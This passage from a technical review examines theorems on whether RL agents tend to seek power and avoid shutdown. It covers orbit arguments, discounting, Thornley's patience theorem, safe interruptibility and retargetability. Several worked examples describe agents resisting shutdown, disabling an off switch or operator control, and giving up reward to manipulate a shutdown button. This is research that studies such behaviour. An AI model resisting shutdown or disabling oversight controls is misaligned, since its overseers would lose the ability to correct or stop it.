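For Turner and colleagues, an "orbit" is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning the same rewards to different states. "Most" means that in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour one option as favour the other. Whether a real agent is equally likely to have each of these reward functions is a separate question.

Their Proposition 6.9 generalises the swap. Each policy produces a list of discounted visits, which records how often the agent is in each state, with a visit after t steps counting as γ^t. The policy's value is found by multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and adding the results. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every list available after action B into a list available after action A, and that the agent can reach the states in question only through these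 two actions. Then, for every γ from 0 to 1, A is optimal for at least as many members of each orbit as B is.

Turner and colleagues call the symmetries that this requires "hard-to-satisfy", and a small change to the example shows why. Suppose the robot has to pass through the workshop and can't stay there. Shutdown has a reward of 9, the workshop 0, the storeroom 8 and the yard 2. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and the storeroom, shutting down is worth 8 per step and staying on is worth 9γ, because the robot spends its first step in the workshop. At any γ below 8/9, shutting down is optimal both before and after the swap. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the workshop instead makes staying on optimal in this case, but not for all rewards. If shutdown has a reward of 9, the workshop 8 and the other rooms 0, then at γ = 0.5 shutting down is optimal both before and after that swap.

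### Average reward and shutdown

Theorem 6.13 covers environments like this one, but only for agents that maximise average reward. The workshop's reward then makes no difference, so swapping shutdown and the storeroom always works. The theorem compares sets of long-run behaviours, each described by the fraction of time the agent spends in each state in the limit. Suppose the first set contains a relabelled copy of the second, and neither shares any states with the remaining behaviours that could be uniquely best. Then in each orbit, average-reward maximisers end up in the first set for at least as many reward functions as in the second.

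Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where an agent can remain. If there is at least one other such state, agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in the first. They may still pass through it, as a robot can pause in the middle of a room and then leave. But a robot can't leave a shutdown state, so one that ends up elsewhere has never been shut down. Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid shutdown. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run behaviours. For most reward functions, a player who maximises average reward avoids dying immediately.

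### How far away the options are

The following calculation, original to this report, shows how much the shutdown claim depends on γ. Shutdown leads to one permanent state, while staying on leads through a sequence of k intermediate states to a choice of three permanent states. All rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1].

Multiply all totals by 1 − γ and ignore the discount on the first step, which is the same for both options. Shutting down is then worth its state's reward, X. Staying on is worth a weighted average W, in which the corridor states together have weight 1 − γ^k and the best of the three final states has weight γ^k. A corridor state has an average reward of 1/2, and the best of three uniform rewards averages 3/4. The average of W is therefore

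(1 − γ^k)/2 + 3γ^k/4 = 1/2 + γ^k/4.

Because X is uniform and W lies between 0 and 1, the probability that X exceeds W is 1 minus the average of W. Shutdown is thus optimal with probability

1/2 − γ^k/4.

| Corridor length k | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
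| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

At γ = 0.99, the probability is close to the average-reward figure when the choice is 10 steps away, but when the choice is 500 steps away, the advantage of staying on has almost disappeared. The effect depends on the distance relative to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here. At that distance, the advantage has shrunk by nearly two thirds, and options much further away hardly affect the agent's decision.

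Increasing the number of final states from three to a thousand does not make up for distance. With a thousand, the probability that shutdown is optimal is 0.001 for average reward, but still 0.497 at γ = 0.99 and k = 500.

In this calculation, staying on is optimal for most reward functions at every γ above 0, though the majority can be slim. This depends on the corridor being as rewarding, on average, as shutdown. If the corridor states have no reward, for example because resisting shutdown takes time away from the task, then shutdown is optimal with probability 1 − 3γ^k/4. At γ = 0.99, this probability is 0.32 for k = 10 but exceeds one half from k = 41, where shutdown becomes optimal for most reward functions.

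### Values of γ just below 1

The average-reward theorem can fail as soon as γ is below 1. The average figures in the table change gradually for γ near 1, but the theorem is a stronger claim about every orbit.

The corridor example with k = 10 has 15 states, including the start. If one state has a reward of 0 and the others have a reward of 1, there are 15 possible arrangements. Shutting down is better in the 10 arrangements where the 0 is in the corridor, because it avoids the one unrewarded step. Staying on is better only when the 0 is in the shutdown state, and the other four arrangements are ties. These counts hold at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. With average reward, shutting down is never better, staying on is better in one arrangement, and the other 14 are ties.

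If no two rewards are equal, a γ close enough to 1 makes staying on optimal in most arrangements again, but how close depends on the rewards. Suppose one state has a reward of 0 and the other 14 have different rewards between 0.995 and 1. At γ = 0.99, shutdown is still optimal in at least two thirds of the arrangements. So in this environment no single γ below 1 is high enough for every reward function, although uniform random rewards would seldom produce a set like this.

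Turner and colleagues do prove something about γ near 1, but it concerns power. They define an agent's power in a state s as

((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the best total that it can earn from s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, power is 1/2 in a shutdown state, and 2/3 in a state where the agent can remain or move to one other permanent state. Power changes continuously up to γ = 1, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1.

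This does not extend the claim about shutdown, because the action that leads to more power may not be optimal. In an example from their appendix, at γ = 1, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. They leave the connection between average reward and optimal behaviour at γ near 1 to future work. They also conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

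### How the condition gets lost

Later summaries often omit the restriction to average reward. In the abstract of his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) writes that "most reward functions have optimal policies which avoid deactivation" without mentioning the restriction. A reader could reasonably assume that the claim also covers discounted reward.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the theorems, moves Corollary 6.14 to a footnote and derives shutdown avoidance from a version of Proposition 6.9. He states that in one of Turner and colleagues' environments, which has eight states, most reward functions favour entering the room on the left over shutting down, for any γ. The agent cannot remain at the room's entrance, and it can remain in only one of the room's two other states. Suppose one of the eight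 states has a reward of 0 and the others have a reward of 1. Shutting down is optimal and going left is not if the 0 is at the entrance or in the state where the agent could remain. The reverse is true only if the 0 is in the shutdown state. Two placements of the 0 therefore favour shutting down and one favours going left, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Thorstad's own objections don't depend on γ, so this doesn't affect them, but his restatement attributes a stronger theorem to Turner and colleagues than they proved.

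Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead put the condition on γ into their theorem. They consider a trained agent in a new situation and assume that it is equally likely to have learned any goal compatible with its training. Their proof swaps the rewards of shutdown and a state that the agent can keep revisiting. The swap works if the expected discounted number of visits to that state is above 1. For a final state in the corridor example, this number is

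γ^k/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, γ^k/(1 − γ) is about 90 for k = 10 and 0.66 for k = 500, and the condition holds up to k = 458. If n states qualify, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Here n = 3, so at least three quarters of the goals do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) keeps the requirement of a high γ when it restates this result, and criticizes the assumption that the goals are equally likely.

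However, Krakovna and Kramar also count the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let the agent collect it forever. Krakovna and Kramar exclude negative rewards as well. With uniform rewards, γ = 0.99 and k = 10, shutting down is then worth at most 1, while staying on is worth about 73 on average. The probability that shutdown is optimal falls from 0.27 to practically zero. How the model counts the reward for shutdown therefore matters more here than whether γ is 0.99 or 1. Anyone who cites either theorem should explain why its way of counting suits their system.

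Their condition on γ also shows only where the proof works. In the corridor, we can swap shutdown with the first intermediate state instead. If shutting down is strictly best, its single reward exceeds everything the agent would get by staying on, including the reward of that first state. After the swap, staying on is better. This works at any γ, so a bare majority for staying on does not require a high γ in this environment. The proof needs the high γ to reach the three-quarters figure.

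### Patience as an explicit condition

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) treats the agent's attitude to time as part of the mechanism. The agent has a shutdown button that it could try to protect or press. Doing either takes time and other resources, so one might hope that the agent would not find it worthwhile. Thornley's Third Theorem is about how much an agent would give up to manipulate the button.

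A number, which Thornley calls a utility, represents how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. Let ⟨i, j⟩ be a history with utility i at an earlier step and j at a later one, with all other steps held fixed. In ⟨i, shutdown⟩, someone presses the button at the later step and the agent gets nothing more. The agent is patient about a particular trade if it prefers

⟨i − e, j + x⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, and ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − y⟩.

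In words, it would give up e now to gain x later, and it would not accept e now at the price of losing y later. The theorem states that such an agent also prefers at least one of

⟨i − e, j + x⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, or ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − y⟩.

It will therefore give up e at the earlier step to prevent or cause a later button press.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, that its preferences are transitive, and that it can compare any two options. The last condition is that the agent is indifferent between histories with the same utilities at each step and the same time of shutdown. The proof compares ⟨i, j⟩ with ⟨i, shutdown⟩. If the agent prefers ⟨i, j⟩, by transitivity it also prefers ⟨i − e, j + x⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩. If it prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩, the other conclusion follows in the same way. If it is indifferent,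 both conclusions follow.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. He suggests that a useful agent should at least prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If the agent is also indifferent to adding a step without discoveries before shutdown, it will give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent shutdown at the second and discover 101 facts then.

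Thornley defines patience by such trades rather than by γ, so the theorem also covers agents that discount in other ways. For an agent with a fixed γ, the 101 later facts are worth 101γ facts now. It will give up to 50 facts to prevent shutdown at γ = 0.5, up to 90 at γ = 0.9 and up to 99 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 it accepts no such trade, and the theorem does not apply.

Thornley attributes the theorem's conclusion to the agent's patience, so the failure at γ = 0 is no objection to the theorem. It does suggest a way to design safer agents, and Thornley considers training agents to be impatient by giving them less reward for later achievements. But an agent that ignores the future is of little use, and any increase in its patience also increases what it would sacrifice to control the button. The agent will leave the button alone only if manipulating it would always require a greater sacrifice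 than the agent is willing to make.

The value of preventing shutdown depends heavily on γ when the agent expects to run for a long time. If preventing shutdown secures 101 facts at every later step, it is worth 101γ/(1 − γ) facts to the agent, which is 909 at γ = 0.9 and 9,999 at γ = 0.99. A developer who raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 so that the agent plans further ahead would have to make the agent lose eleven times as much reward for manipulating the button. The developer would also have to check that the trained agent is no more patient than the γ in its reward function implies.

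## Testing Markov structure

People use the word "Markov" for two assumptions in the definition of an MDP. The first is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The second is that the reward at each step depends only on the current state, or on the current state and action.

The dynamics can fail to be Markov while the reward remains Markov, and vice versa. If the operator of the conveyor belt cuts the power at the third refusal, the dynamics depend on the past, but the reward does not, because the agent still earns 1 for every step on which it carries on. If the operator instead halves the reward after the third refusal, only the reward depends on the past. A reviewer should test the two assumptions separately, since a theorem may need only one. A well-known result about learning agents that accept interruption needs Markov dynamics, while the power-seeking theorems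 depend much more on Markov reward.

### Adding the history to the state

There is a standard reply to anyone who objects to the Markov property: if the next state depends on the past, put the past into the state. Let the new state be the whole history,

h_t = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t).

The next history is the current one with an action and a state added, so its probability depends only on the current history and the action. For the belt, the history includes the number of refusals, so the agent can foresee the power cut. Any reward that depends on the past also becomes a function of the current history, which now serves as the state.

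This works for every process, whatever its dynamics, and it seems to cost nothing. The cost appears in the theorem's other assumptions.

If each state is a full history, no state occurs twice, because each history is longer than the last. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are more than a million possible ten-step histories. A learning theorem that requires the agent to try each action in each state repeatedly cannot apply. The world-model theorem has the same problem, because its agent must return to the box, but it can never return to the same state.

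Over an infinite horizon, there are also infinitely many histories, which causes the same trouble for finite-state proofs as infinitely many beliefs did.

The permutation arguments behind the power-seeking theorems require states that can be exchanged. Turner and colleagues' corollary about shutdown compares states in which an agent can remain. If states are histories, no such states exist, because even an agent that has shut down moves to a new, longer history at each step. The corollary, though not false, therefore has no implications for this model.

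If the agent can calculate a belief about the hidden state, it can use that belief as a shorter summary of the past. It can also keep only the last few observations and actions, which leaves a finite number of states that recur. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) bounds the resulting loss in terms of the length of the memory and how quickly new observations correct a mistaken belief.

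### Safely interruptible agents

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* how a human operator could repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In its announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented the result as a new approach to corrigibility. The target claim is something like "we can train agents that do not learn to resist being stopped".

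In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own policy π with an interruption policy, such as stepping back from a cliff. If I(h) is the probability that the operator's signal calls for an interruption after history h, the agent follows

θ_t I(h) π_INT + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π,

where θ_t is a number below 1 that rises towards 1. The agent's policy is safely interruptible if, for every I and every interruption policy, some such sequence θ_t has the following effect. As the agent learns under interruption, the value of continuing with π undisturbed approaches the value of the best policy for a world without interruptions. In other words, the agent should come to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. In the strong version of the definition the gap itself shrinks to zero, and in the weak version its average over time does.

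Keeping θ_t below 1 lets the agent keep exploring. Suppose there are two actions, and θ_t = 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state, while the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n. If the operator and the agent currently prefer the same action, the agent tries the other one with probability 1/(2n). It tries that action only about seven times in the first million visits, but the number of tries grows without limit, which is enough for the proof.

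Whether a learner is safely interruptible depends on its update rule. Q-learning keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After a step that earns r and leads to s′, it updates the entry to

(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next. If an interruption forces that action, its low value enters Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's.

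In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample to Sarsa, the discount factor γ is 0.5. In the first state, the agent can take action b, which gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it there, or action a, which gives 1 and leads to a second state. In the second state, a gives 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives 0. Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 2 and always taking b in the first state is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time in the second state, starting with a is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still estimates the value of a as 2.

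The repair for Sarsa is to update with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes the same repair as a corrective reward equal to the difference between the two updates. For Q-learning this difference is zero.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that interruptions depend only on the current state. They say in a footnote that most of their results don't need this assumption and that it simplifies the proofs, which clearly marks it as a tractability assumption. Later work by Langlois and Everitt (2021) supports them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* embeds interruptions in a larger model, where the action the agent carries out can depend in any way on its state and its whole policy. It proves that Q-learning still converges to the values for the unmodified MDP, provided the agent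 keeps trying every action in every state.

They also trained four algorithms in a small grid world where the agent could disable its off switch. Q-learning and the repaired form of Sarsa did not disable it. Ordinary Sarsa did, and so did an evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies with more total reward. In a second task, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but this made many of its later moves random. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa drank the whisky because they did not account for the change to their later actions, just as they had not accounted for interruptions.

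### A state that leaves something out

The proof for Q-learning relies on an earlier theorem that the algorithm's values converge to the correct ones if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions change how often the agent tries an action, but not the probabilities of what follows, because under the Markov property those depend only on the current state and action. If the state leaves out information that affects what happens next, interruptions can change what the agent observes after taking an action in that state.

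This example is original to this report. A warehouse robot starts each round at a charging station and takes either a main route or a side route to a door. The passage behind the door is clear or blocked, and the two cases look the same from outside. The robot can wait at the door, which is worth 0.5, or go through. If the passage is clear, it reaches a loading dock worth 1. If the passage is blocked, it reaches a dead end worth 0. The main route leads to a clear passage 80 per cent of the time and the side route 20 per cent of the time. Taking the side route also subtracts 0.1 from the total reward for battery use. Each round is a separate episode without discounting.

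Without interruptions, a Q-learner takes the main route, learns that going through the door is worth 0.8, and goes through. Suppose the operator diverts it to the side route in a share of rounds that rises towards 100 per cent, as the definition requires. It then nearly always reaches the door after a diversion, so it learns that going through is worth 0.2 and prefers to wait. If the interruptions stopped, it would take the main route and wait, earning 0.5 instead of 0.8. More training under interruption does not reduce this gap, so Q-learning is not safely interruptible here.

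The robot has learned a bad habit but has not yet learned to resist the operator. We can test whether it will by letting it disable the operator's control for the current round, at a penalty of 0.1, and adding a light that shows it at the station and at the door whether the control is on. With the control off, nobody diverts the robot, so it learns that going through is worth 0.8. The two cases in the table differ only in whether the robot remembers its route when it reaches the door.

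| What the robot knows at the door | Value of taking the main route | Value of disabling the control first |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the control is on | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Whether the control is on, and which route it took | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Without the memory, the robot disables the control whenever it can, and would do so at any penalty below 0.3. The theorem certifies this algorithm as safe, yet the robot's behavior contradicts the target claim. With the memory, the robot learns that going is worth 0.8 after the main route and 0.2 after the side route, however often the operator diverts it, so it has no reason to disable the control. Remembering one action is enough here because the route is the only part of the past that affects the passage.

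Moderate interruption can leave the outcome to chance. Suppose the operator diverts the robot in 30 per cent of rounds and disabling the control reduces the reward by 0.2. A robot without the memory that usually takes the main route values that route at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Disabling the control is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the robot keeps taking the main route. But if it usually disables the control, almost all its arrivals with the control on follow a diversion. It then values the main route at only 0.5 and keeps disabling the control. Each habit reinforces itself, and early experience may decide which one the robot acquires. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, gives the general reason: in a non-Markov environment, the transition probabilities an agent observes depend on the policy it follows.

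*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2023) proves that, in such cases, Q-learning converges to the correct values for an artificial MDP, provided that the numbers of states and actions are finite and long-run averages converge. The rewards and transition probabilities of this MDP are averages over whatever the state leaves out, weighted according to the agent's behaviour during learning. In the warehouse, interruptions change the weight on clear passages from 80 to 20 and the weight on blocked passages from 20 to 80.

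Kara and Yüksel's example is a machine with a fault that comes and goes. A fault breaks the machine and makes any repair fail, and it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting into the next step. The learner sees only whether the machine works. A broken machine costs 1.5 per step, an attempted repair costs 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.7. The learner repairs the machine whenever it is broken, and the total discounted cost is about 1.66. If the learner's state also includes whether the machine worked one step earlier, it repairs the machine only when it was already broken at that earlier step, and the cost falls to about 1.59.

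The reason is that the first learner averages two different cases. With random exploration, a repair would succeed 53 per cent of the time when the machine is broken. The figure is 40 per cent just after a breakdown, because the fault probably persists, and 58 per cent on later steps. The longer memory separates these cases, though Kara and Yüksel note that even this state is not Markov.

Learned values can be useful even if the state is not exactly Markov. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) shows that they are close to correct if the state predicts the next observation almost as well as the whole history does. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that Q-learning converges, without the behaviour policy directly affecting the result, if all histories that count as one state have the same optimal value for each action. This condition is weaker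 than the Markov property, but the warehouse door example still fails it because going has a value of 0.8 after one route and 0.2 after the other.

Anyone who cites the interruptibility theorem for a real system should therefore list what the interruptions change and check that the agent's state records it. An interruption may leave a robot in an unusual place, with a half-finished task, or with less time before a deadline. If other agents are learning too, what follows an action may also depend on what they have learned so far. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not extend naturally to several agents, which may learn from each other's interruptions as well as their own.

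Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result that doesn't require Markov states. Their agent has a list of all computable deterministic environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history, apart from occasional periods of exploration. A single contradictory observation rules out an environment for good, so the agent never needs to return to an earlier situation. This avoids the problem of treating histories as states, but the theorem assumes a deterministic environment, so it doesn't cover the warehouse. No computer could run the agent, and the conclusion is only the weak version, about the average gap over time.

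That average may take a very long time to improve. The theorem lets the probability of interruption rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which is about 93 per cent after a million steps. If the operator signals for an interruption at every step, the chance that ten consecutive exploration steps then go uninterrupted is about one in 250 billion. This result is good evidence that safe interruptibility does not require a Markov environment in principle, but weak evidence about a Q-learner with an incomplete state.

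### Rewards on states, observations or histories

The power-seeking theorems raise a different question, because their agents already know how the environment works. Turner and colleagues assumed an MDP, but in a 2022 follow-up Turner and Tadepalli dropped both full observability and the assumption that agents act optimally. Turner has also argued that the theorems fundamentally compare sets of available outcomes, and that MDPs are just one way of generating such sets. He found that it matters a great deal which things the agent's objective can distinguish.

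A small deterministic example shows why. An agent first chooses "off" or "on", then presses one of two keys at each of two steps. If it chose "on", a display shows 0 or 1 depending on the key, but if it chose "off", the display stays blank whichever key it presses.

Suppose first that the agent's utility depends on the full history of actions and observations. There are eight possible histories, four beginning with "off" and four with "on". If their utilities are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each history is equally likely to be the best, so "off" is best with probability 4/8.

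Now suppose utility depends only on what the display shows. "Off" leads to a single sequence, blank then blank, while "on" can lead to 00, 01, 10 or 11. With independent random utilities for these five sequences, "off" is best with probability 1/5.

An MDP's reward function is even more restricted. It assigns a reward to each display (blank, 0 or 1) and adds up the rewards over the two steps. After "on", the agent does best by repeating whichever digit has the higher reward, so "off" is best only if blank has the highest of the three rewards, which happens with probability 1/3.

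| What the objective depends on | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sequence of observations | 1/5 | 1/1,025 |
| Current observation, added up over steps | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The strength of the tendency to avoid "off" depends on the assumption that reward is a function of the current state. The tendency becomes much stronger if utility is instead defined over sequences of observations, and it disappears if utility is defined over full histories.

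This also explains the effect of adding the history to the state. The dynamics of the display stay the same, and a reward function that ignores the history still favours the same actions. But "most reward functions" now refers to a far larger set, in which almost every function depends on which keys the agent pressed. The number in the first row therefore replaces the number in the third, although the agent and its surroundings have not changed.

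The figure of one half also rests on assumptions, including that the environment is deterministic. Suppose the display after "on" shows a random digit at each step, whatever the agent presses, and the utilities of full histories are uniform on [0, 1]. After "off" the agent can pick the best of four histories with certainty, while after "on" it can only choose between utilities averaged over several histories. "Off" is then best about 75 per cent of the time.

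A more important assumption is that the agent goes on pressing keys after it has chosen "off". Formal models usually let an agent act in every state, including shutdown, because this keeps the definitions uniform. But a system that has shut down does nothing. If its history ends at "off", there is one history after "off" and four after "on", so "off" is best with probability 1/5 even when utility depends on full histories. The result of 1/2 is right for an agent that has lost its influence but can still act, like a robot locked in an empty room, but for actual shutdown it results from the convenient assumption that the agent keeps acting.

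### Which objectives the target claim concerns

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems support the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk. That claim is about systems people will build, so anyone who relies on the theorems has to say what those systems' objectives will depend on.

One argument for defining objectives over states or observations is that people build AI systems to get results. A warehouse owner wants the boxes on the shelves and rarely cares which motor commands put them there. In the example above, most objectives of this kind favour keeping control of the surroundings.

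The opposing argument is that an expected-utility maximiser need not have an objective that depends on outcomes. For any behaviour, one can write a utility function over full histories that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function. The fact that a system maximises some utility function therefore does not imply that it will seek power, and anyone who claims that it will needs a separate argument that its utility depends on outcomes.

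A critic of Turner's approach objected that adding a log of the agent's actions to a complex world completely changes the count of reward functions, even though it should not change whether capable agents tend to seek resources. The critic concluded that one should weight reward functions by how likely people are to build systems with them, for example by giving simple ones more weight. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of n key presses takes about n bits, so few simple reward functions would single one out.

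Turner answered that the log in this objection is peculiar because it records the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. An ordinary security camera would then stop showing any effect of those choices. In the display example, a log that still works after "off" gives four distinct records and restores the probability of 1/2. If the keyboard loses power along with the display, the log stays blank and the probability is 1/5. Turner also doubted that simplicity settles the matter, since some objectives about actions are simple too, such as "press the first key at every step".

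The critic seems right that we can infer little about the systems people will build from a uniform count of reward functions alone. But weighting the functions by simplicity or likelihood instead gives up the theorem's main attraction, that it needs no detailed assumptions about goals. The conclusion would then depend on the weighting, which someone would have to defend.

Developers may also want objectives that depend partly on actions, such as a rule that rewards switching off when told, whatever the results. The essay *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* argues that people will prefer to deploy agents that follow rules or have limited aims, such as writing good code, partly because they won't trust an agent to calculate the best outcome correctly. It concedes that some of these reasons weaken as systems approach superintelligence.

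The display example gives a rough idea of how strong such a rule would have to be. If utilities over the five observation sequences are independent and uniform on [0, 1], "off" is best 20 per cent of the time. Adding a bonus of 0.5 to "off" when someone has asked for it raises this to 69 per cent, and a bonus of 1 makes it certain. A useful way to assess such a system is therefore to compare the weight its training has given the rule with the most the system could gain by breaking it.

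Turner now regards his comparison of objectives as correct mathematics with no practical bearing on alignment, because a trained system does not necessarily have its reward function as its goal. If he is right, a reviewer cannot tell what the system's goal depends on from the form of the reward, even when the reward is defined on states. It would be more relevant to test what the system's choices respond to, for example whether it still prefers one action over another when both lead to the same result.

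## Testing whether a weaker assumption gives the same result

If a conclusion holds after one of its assumptions is changed, that assumption was stronger than necessary, but the reviewer still doesn't know what the conclusion needs. To find out, the reviewer can look for the weakest condition from which the conclusion follows, then check whether the paper's explanation names that condition. If it doesn't, the explanation may credit the wrong mechanism.

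To look for a weaker assumption, the reviewer finds the line of the proof that uses the current one, writes down the fact that line needs from it, and makes that fact the new assumption. The reviewer repeats this until a counterexample shows that the conclusion needs at least this much. In the off-switch game, this led from "the human sees the whole state" to "the AI knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't". Because the weakest condition that guarantees a conclusion is the conclusion itself, it is better to stop at a condition that someone can check without already knowing whether the conclusion holds.

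The power-seeking theorems suit this test because they came with a proposed mechanism. Turner and colleagues wanted to clarify whether highly intelligent agents tend to seek power, and they used optimal policies to represent high intelligence. Their mechanism therefore included both optimal choice and symmetries in the environment that give an agent more options if it stays on.

### The counting argument without optimal choice

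*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result does not require the agent to choose optimally. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach either a cherry or an apple. A utility function assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in some order. The table gives the chance that each of five choosers ends up with the ghost under each of the six possible orders.

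| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer | Random | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The maximiser takes the outcome with the highest utility and the minimiser takes the one with the lowest. The satisficer picks at random among those worth at least 3, the random chooser picks among all three outcomes, and the stubborn chooser always takes the ghost.

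Two of the six utility functions favour the ghost, and the maximiser dies under both. In either one, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives a function that favours fruit, under which the maximiser survives. These swaps turn the first row into the third and fourth, and the second row into the fifth and sixth, so each function that favours the ghost is matched with a different two that favour fruit.

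The general version needs some notation. Let θ be the parameter that steers the chooser, which here is the utility function. Let A be the set containing only the ghost, B the set containing both fruits, and p(A | θ) the probability that the chooser picks an outcome from A. The chooser is retargetable from A to B by n permutations if the following holds for every θ with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ):

1. Each of the n permutations turns θ into a parameter under which B is more likely than A.
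2. Each permuted parameter still belongs to the set of parameters under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different ones.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that, under these conditions, at least n times as many parameters in every orbit favour B as favour A. Suppose that N parameters in an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into N different parameters, because permutations are invertible. By condition 3, the results of different permutations don't overlap, so there are nN of them. All of these favour B by condition 1 and belong to the set by condition 2. In the table, N and n are both 2, which accounts for the four rows where the maximiser survives.

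The same two swaps work for the minimiser, which also dies in only two rows, and for a chooser that merely picks better outcomes with higher probability. One such chooser in the paper takes the ghost 99.3 per cent of the time in the first row and 0.7 per cent of the time after the ghost and the cherry swap utilities. The satisficer favours fruit in two rows and is indifferent in the other four. The paper's caption wrongly states that it favours fruit in two thirds of the rows, as the other choosers do, but the theorem still holds because ties don't count and the satisficer never favours the ghost.

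The random chooser qualifies for a different reason: the three conditions apply only to parameters that favour the ghost, and it has none, since it picks fruit two thirds of the time in every row. "Retargetable" is an odd word for it, because it ignores its utility function. Its qualifying also depends on its picking at random among outcomes rather than actions. A chooser that ignored utility and went left 60 per cent of the time would favour the ghost in all six rows. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

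The stubborn chooser fails the first condition because it takes the ghost after every permutation. More generally, Turner and Tadepalli prove that a chooser qualifies if its decisions depend only on the expected utilities of its options, provided that B contains n copies of A. One can check this condition without working out any decisions. The stubborn chooser violates it by taking the ghost regardless of the ghost's utility.

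### Comparing the new condition with the explanation

Optimal choice is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the result. Suppose Pac-Man maximises perfectly but gets a fixed bonus of 6 for meeting the ghost, on top of the utilities in the table. The ghost's total is then 11 in the third and sixth rows, where the best alternatives are the cherry and the apple respectively, each worth 10. Pac-Man now dies in four rows out of six. He still maximises perfectly, but his choice no longer depends only on the utilities that the argument permutes.

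The minimiser picks the worst available outcome and still avoids the ghost in four of the six rows, so intelligence does not explain the result. The other half of Turner and colleagues' explanation holds up better, because the argument still depends on there being more outcomes on one side than on the other.

The random chooser also shows that Turner and Tadepalli's conclusion implies little about motives, since the chooser satisfies their theorem without pursuing anything. In his companion paper on these theorems, Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that agents will pursue power. He adds that the usual argument for existential risk requires the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

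A theorem with a weaker assumption is useful because it covers more systems. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to the idea that power is useful across a wide range of goals and environments. Dropping the assumption that agents choose optimally doesn't change the assumptions about their goals.

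### Learned behaviour and partial observation

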